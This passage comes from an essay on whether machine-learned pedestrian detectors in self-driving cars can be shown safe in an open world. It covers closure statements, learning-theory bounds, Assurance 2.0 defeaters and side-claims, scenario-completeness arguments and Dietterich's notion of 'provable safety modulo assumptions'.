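In practice, engineers introduce the closure statement before they measure anything. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025), engineers first identify the relevant scenarios and then apply a metric to the data, so the metric cannot detect a scenario they overlooked, such as one involving foil blankets.

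The comparison is inexact in several ways. A folder of street photographs may include foil blankets that nobody listed, and the detector may have learned to handle them, whereas a rule about boats that leaves out glue contains nothing about glue. If the list of conditions is incomplete, the team cannot use it to show that the data are complete, but the data are not necessarily incomplete.

Which conditions matter also depends on the detector. A missing oar is a problem for anyone who rows, but yellow clothing may make one detector fail and have no effect on another. Retraining can add conditions to the list or remove them, so even a complete list would apply to only one version of the detector.

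Another difference is that a precondition either holds or fails, while a detector misses some proportion of people. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, starts with a condition of the logicians' type. For every input i,

A(i) → G(i, M(i)),

where A stands for the assumptions about the road and the car, M(i) is the system's output, and G is what the output has to satisfy. Burton writes that nobody can in practice prove this for all inputs. He replaces it with a weaker condition, that among the inputs that satisfy A, G holds with at least a certain probability. A single unlisted condition refutes the original requirement but may leave the weaker one intact. If foil blankets turn up in one encounter out of ten million, and the manufacturer accepts one failure in a million, the detector could miss every foil blanket and still meet the target.

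Finally, the engineers have access to the whole detector, whereas a boat's hull may hide a crack. The detector's stored numbers determine its answer to every possible image, so the extra obstacle in the proof must be a fact about the road rather than a hidden part of the program. Examples are which images foil blankets produce there and that the people wrapped in them are pedestrians.

The argument carries over to the claim "we have listed every relevant condition", but it does not show that the detector will fail, or even that the data lack anything. Some critics would say it shows even less, or nothing of interest.

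### "This is only the problem of induction"

Past observations never entail anything about future ones. Bread has nourished people until now, but it does not follow logically that it will tomorrow. If the open-world argument is just this old problem applied to cars, it gives no special reason to worry about training data, because it applies equally to the expectation that bread will nourish people.

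The gap in the vocabulary is a further gap, though, and we can see this by assuming that someone has closed the ordinary one. Suppose a team somehow knows that next year's traffic will match its data exactly in every attribute it recorded. It did not record the colour of people's clothes and, as in the earlier example, the detector misses 2 per cent of people in dark clothes and 20 per cent of people in yellow. If 5 per cent of the people in the data wear yellow, the detector misses

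0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 20 = 2.9 per cent.

If yellow becomes fashionable and half of all pedestrians wear it next year, the figure rises to 11 per cent. The prediction would then be badly wrong, even though the future resembled the past in every recorded respect, as the team had assumed.

The two gaps call for different work, even if a critic is right that philosophers have counted the choice of predicates as part of the problem of induction since Goodman invented "grue". More images of the same kind reduce the error from a small sample, but somebody still has to think of looking at clothes before the data can include a column for clothing.

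Burton and Herd make a similar distinction using a four-level scale from Dow. The lowest two levels concern randomness in the world and degrees of belief. The third concerns how complete the evidence behind a probability is, and the fourth concerns whether people know the structure of what they are studying. They place unknown unknowns at the fourth level, where reliable numbers are no longer available. In their account, only someone with an outside perspective and other knowledge can resolve this uncertainty.

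### "A learned model does not have to see everything"

People use machine learning because a trained detector can recognise pedestrians it has never seen. Premise 2, that the data must cover every relevant condition, therefore looks too strong. Learning theory partly supports this objection.

Suppose a training program picks one of a million candidate detectors, choosing one that makes no mistakes on m training images. Call a candidate bad if it would be wrong about more than 1 per cent of images on the road. If the training images are independent random draws from the images on the road, a bad candidate gets all m of them right with a probability of at most 0.99ᵐ. The probability that any of the million candidates is bad and gets all of them right is at most

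1,000,000 × 0.99ᵐ,

which falls below 5 per cent when m reaches 1,673. With that many images, the team can be 95 per cent confident of choosing a detector with an error rate of at most 1 per cent. This is true whether the road has ten relevant conditions or ten billion, and nobody has to list any of them. Theorists call this *probably approximately correct* learning, an idea that Burton and Herd trace to Leslie Valiant's work of 1984.

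The number of images required grows quickly, but it is not the main difficulty. A network with a million stored numbers of 32 bits each has 2^(32,000,000) possible settings, so the same formula requires about 2.2 billion images. Real networks often do better than such formulas guarantee.

A bigger difficulty is that the result is an average. If people in wheelchairs appear in 0.5 per cent of the images, a detector can miss every one of them and still have an error rate below 1 per cent. The result also requires independent random draws from the images on the road. Burton and Herd point out that real projects often fail to meet the theory's requirements, which include independent samples and a world that stays the same between training and use. Burton also wrote in an earlier paper that nobody can fully characterise how often each kind of input occurs in something as complex as driving.

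The objection therefore succeeds against premise 2 as stated, because a detector can cope with conditions missing from its data. But to rely on this, the team has to show that its images came from the same source as the images the car will encounter, with no kind of situation left out. That is also a closure statement, but it concerns how the team collected the images rather than a list.

### "A camera can only deliver finitely many images"

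A greyscale camera with one million pixels and 256 levels of brightness can deliver

256¹·⁰⁰⁰·⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10²·⁴⁰⁸·²⁴⁰

different images. The number is finite, and the list of them is complete by construction, because the camera cannot produce anything else. If engineers could check the detector's answer to each one, they would not need to know anything about conditions.

Nobody can check all the possible images one by one. A billion computers that had each checked a billion images a second since the Big Bang would have finished about 4 × 10³⁵. But the number of images does not by itself rule out a proof. If a mathematical tool proves that a detector gives the same answer when every pixel in a certain photograph gets at most one level brighter or darker, that proof covers up to 3¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ images, or about 10⁴⁷⁷¹²¹, without listing them. Burton notes that researchers have already proposed this kind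 of formal verification for certain properties of networks.

Such a proof cannot supply the correct label for every image. A life-size photograph of a cyclist on the back of a van may produce the same pixels as a real cyclist at the same distance. The car should respond differently in the two cases, so no single label for that image is right in both. Even with a closed list of images, the list of situations that could produce an image remains open.

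Even when an image contains enough information to determine the answer, someone has to define what counts as correct. Burton uses the example of requiring a car to detect a pedestrian in the road. Engineers would have to specify what counts as a pedestrian, how distant or hidden a pedestrian can be before the detector is no longer required to find them, and how many misses in a row are acceptable. He thinks specifying the correct output for every input is feasible only for the most trivial applications.

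### "Proof is the wrong standard"

Nobody proves that a bridge will stand by ruling out every possible cause of collapse, but people still have good reason to drive across it. Rushby (2020) likewise argues in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* that fully knowing a system is safe would require omniscience, so the most we can have is a well-justified belief. This objection does the most to change how the open-world argument bears on practice, because someone can accept the proof and still question why it should matter to an engineer.

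Aviation shows what a justified belief requires. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) starts from the target for catastrophic failures in airliners, about one in 10⁹ hours of flight. If all we know about a system is that it has run for n hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about 50 per cent. Testing alone would therefore take around 10⁹ hours, or about 115,000 years. Regulators can still certify aircraft because they know more than the test results. If engineers are already 95 per cent confident that a system has no critical faults, n hours of successful testing can support a prediction for about 10 × n hours. Most of the effort goes into justifying that prior confidence, and Bloomfield and Rushby want a written argument to do it.

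Bloomfield and Rushby's approach is called Assurance 2.0, after a 2020 manifesto. *Assurance 2.0* asks engineers to search systematically for reasons to doubt their own arguments. A safety case of this type consists of claims, evidence and the steps that connect them. Many safety cases use steps in which the evidence "strongly suggests" the conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby reject these and require the supporting claims in each reasoning step to *entail* the claim above them, because a merely suggestive step leaves a gap that may hide a danger.

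When engineers argue that a system is safe because each hazard on a list is under control, the conclusion follows only if the list contains every hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby call this additional premise a *side-claim*. It must state that the engineers have identified all the hazards and considered them both singly and in combination. Because the argument includes this closure statement explicitly, an assessor can see it and object. To support it, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest evidence that the engineers used a well-accepted method of hazard analysis and applied it diligently.

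They require the case as a whole to be *indefeasible* rather than certain. This means that the engineers have dealt with all credible doubts so thoroughly that they are confident no remaining doubt could change the decision.

### Defeaters

A *defeater* is a stated reason why a step in an argument might fail. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two kinds in the templates they drew up for Dstl. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, such as a test in which the detector missed a child. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt the support for the claim, such as the discovery that the test images came from the same street as the training images.

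*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) uses the example of an electrician who has installed a light. The argument divides the claim that the light is OK into three claims, that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK, and adds a side-claim that nothing else needs considering.

1. An assessor attaches a defeater to the side-claim: these three cases are not enough.
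2. To investigate, the electrician considers whether the bulb, switch or wiring might work now but fail soon.
3. The bulb is an LED, which lasts a long time, so the worry about the bulb is false.
4. Nobody has looked into the future of the switch or the wiring, so those worries remain open.
5. The defeater is therefore neither confirmed nor refuted. The side-claim becomes *unsupported*, and so does the claim that the light is OK.

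The electrician then has to revise the claim to say how long the light should last, because the original argument had no term for time. In database terms, the defeater revealed a missing column, and a person had to think of it.

Other engineers prefer to argue by elimination, a method that Bloomfield and colleagues trace to Francis Bacon in 1620. They start from the claim that the light is faulty and try to refute every reason why it might be. This method needs the same closure statement, though it sounds more sceptical. The engineer also needs the reverse of each rule, that the light is faulty *only if* the bulb, the switch or the wiring is, because "If the bulb is broken, the light is faulty" does not imply that a light with a good bulb works. Bloomfield and colleagues warn against taking that reversal for granted, and note that it is valid when "if" can be strengthened to "if and only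 if". Clark made the same change to complete his databases.

### Comparison with circumscription

The claim "We have found all the hazards" resembles the conclusion that a program reaches by circumscription, that nothing prevents the crossing. Both are defeasible, since one new hazard would overturn either. But the program can reach its conclusion without anyone having examined the boat, whereas Assurance 2.0 requires evidence that someone has searched for hazards.

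The two methods also differ in how they handle vague doubts. In Assurance 2.0, an assessor can attach a defeater that amounts to "I think there's something missing here", and the case stays open until someone investigates. A program that uses circumscription can't use such a remark, because it specifies no obstacle and so adds no fact. Schubert's reader behaved like the assessor, becoming unsure about the gun after being told that another action either did or did not take place.

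Bloomfield and colleagues considered borrowing from non-monotonic logic but decided that its aims differed from theirs. Such logics are used to draw conclusions from rules that have exceptions, such as the rule that birds fly unless they are penguins. When a defeater is confirmed in a safety case, engineers should repair the argument, and perhaps the system, instead of reasoning around the exception. In this respect their approach is closer to that of Schubert, who kept ordinary deduction and treated his closure statements as defeasible.

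*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, including Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) nevertheless links safety cases to logic programming by translating them into programs that use negation as failure. One of its examples is an argument meant to convince a father that a student, Tim, can safely drive his son to a football game. The argument covers Tim's licence and record but leaves out the condition of his car. A program can detect this omission from the absence of a claim about the car, but presumably only if one of its rules calls for such a claim.

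The software that supports Assurance 2.0 also uses a closed-world rule. It treats each step as sound unless somebody has attached a defeater. Bloomfield and colleagues chose this over having reviewers tick a box for every step they accept. As a result, a step that nobody has read looks the same as one that has survived a careful review, so this way of keeping records is sensible only if people actually review the steps.

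### How good is the evidence that all hazards have been found?

Rushby raises this question in his slides, and in *Indefeasible Assurance* he answers that hazard analysis provides the evidence, by describing the method and how diligently the engineers applied it. That is evidence about the search for hazards, and how much we can infer from it about the road depends on how often similar searches have missed something. People can check this in an industry with decades of accident reports, but the record for trained perception systems is much shorter.

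An error here is also unusually serious. Rushby compares weak evidence, such as a small number of tests, with evidence that is missing because nobody addressed some hazard. Engineers can express weak evidence as a lower probability, but a missed hazard makes confidence collapse.

Assurance 2.0 does allow engineers to put a number on their doubt about the list. By default, the doubt about a claim is the sum of the doubts about everything that supports it. If an engineer assigns a doubt of 0.01 to each of three hazards and 0.05 to the side-claim that there are no others, the total is

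0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.08.

Perfect control of the three hazards would reduce this only to 0.05. The entry for the side-claim serves a similar purpose to the leak term for unlisted causes of a car's failure to start, but it is judged rather than measured. Bloomfield and colleagues use these calculations mainly to decide where more work is needed. They concede that confidence can fall short even in an indefeasible case, because no one can declare a hazard analysis perfect.

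Looking for defeaters in a safety case raises the same difficulty, because nobody can list all the potential ones. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a safety case as incomplete until engineers have dismissed every potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. In practice the search can end, because engineers have to answer only *credible* doubts, not every doubt a critic could invent. What counts as credible depends on what people know at the time, so the same paper calls for a way to deal with threats discovered after deployment. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording why engineers dismissed a defeater and which assumptions they relied on, for instance that the data were representative. If an assumption later fails, reviewers know which doubts to reopen.

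Bloomfield and Rushby's paper mainly addresses conventional systems such as flight control, and they deal with machine learning elsewhere. They write that justified confidence requires a near-complete understanding of how a system works and what its hazards are. Their standard addresses the objection that proof is too much to ask, but it does not follow that a trained pedestrian detector can meet it.

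### Arguing that a set of scenarios is complete

In *Towards a Completeness Argumentation for Scenario Concepts*, Glasmacher, Weber and Eckstein (2024) tried to support a closure statement about traffic directly. A *scenario concept* divides traffic into categories, such as following another vehicle or turning across its path, so that engineers can test a car on each. Glasmacher and colleagues distinguish *coverage*, which is a matter of degree, as in "the tests cover 80 per cent of the scenarios", from *completeness*, which a concept either has or lacks. A concept is sufficiently complete for a purpose if it adequately captures all the relevant driving situations.

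Their method breaks the claim of completeness into smaller claims and sets a counter-hypothesis against each, for example that some basic scenario is missing. Engineers then try to confirm or refute each counter-hypothesis. Sometimes knowledge of the system is enough. A radar cannot detect colour, so leaving colour out does not make a set of scenarios for a radar incomplete. In other cases, engineers need recordings of real traffic.

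Glasmacher and colleagues tried their rules on drone recordings of four urban intersections in Germany, which contained 13,499 trajectories of road users. They identified 59,253 basic scenarios, with at least one in every second of the recordings. New types of scenario became rarer as they added data, as one would expect if few were left to find.

They required rules that state what each category contains, so that an unfamiliar event can fail to match. If the categories were "vehicle" and "everything else", this result would be worthless, because the second category would include every object that is not a vehicle and no recording could ever contain an unclassified one.

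Even so, a second of traffic counts as classified when one scenario matches it. If a car is following a lorry while a mattress slides off the lorry's roof, that second still counts as classified because "following" matches. The trial also left out perception and assumed a car that responds only to the movements of other road users, so it does not test whether a list of conditions for a pedestrian detector is complete. Glasmacher and colleagues describe the four intersections as far from complete for any reasonable domain, and they expect to update the concept when new types of road user appear. Their method makes it possible to refute a closure statement, which most lists of scenarios do not.

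### Catching the effects of unlisted causes

Engineers can also try to make the list matter less. In Burton's causal model, a gap in the data leads to a weakness in the trained model. A triggering condition exposes the weakness, the model gives a wrong output, and the car acts dangerously unless something downstream corrects the error. Engineers can break this chain early, by improving the data, or late, by checking the output while the car is driving. For example, a car could brake for any solid object that the laser scanner detects in its path, regardless of the camera's output. This would protect a person wrapped in a foil blanket even if nobody had thought of that case.

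A late check depends on a shorter list, the ways an error can turn into harm, but that list also needs a closure statement. If the foil also scatters the laser beam, both sensors may fail together.

Burton continues this work with Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium. They analyse what causes uncertainty in safety arguments for AI-based systems and compare the result with what engineers achieve for conventional ones. They conclude that a combination of extensions to existing methods "may go some way" to reducing the gaps, but do not claim to close them, which fits the view of Nolte and colleagues that some risk always remains.

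### "Safety in an open world cannot be proved"

The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich stated the strong view in these words during an online discussion of a proposal for provably safe self-driving cars. He argues that a proof would need a perfect measure of what the system does not know, and he considers such a measure impossible.

Dietterich regards the problem of measuring uncertainty as solved for familiar conditions, but he is less optimistic about new ones. A program can recognise something new only if its internal representation of images separates unfamiliar things from familiar ones. If it represents the rider of an electric scooter exactly as it represents pedestrians, no later calculation can tell them apart. Dietterich believes that nobody can guarantee a representation without such overlaps, and that engineers can at best make it capture all the variation they know about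 in the environment. The vocabulary gap therefore also exists inside the network, where people did not choose the terms.

Dietterich's opponent in the discussion accepted the general claim but denied that it defeats the narrower aim of building cars that do not cause accidents. A programmer can prove that code is free of certain known flaws, and the proof is useful even though a criminal may still trick an employee into revealing a password. Dietterich then suggested the name "provable safety modulo assumptions" for safety that engineers have proved under stated assumptions, and his opponent adopted it. Engineers could measure progress by how far they reduce the assumptions.

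On this version the two largely agree, and the proof about lists supports both. It shows that the records alone cannot establish completeness, so any proof of safety on the road has to assume a closure statement. Some closure statements may still be reasonable to believe.

Dietterich also stressed that engineers have to maintain safety after a system goes into use, by looking for anomalies and near misses, finding their causes and changing the design. He thought the biggest threat to this work is often budget cuts and staff turnover in the organisation responsible for it. If a manufacturer dismisses the people who read reports from the road, nobody will add new defeaters to its safety case, even if its cars are failing in new ways.
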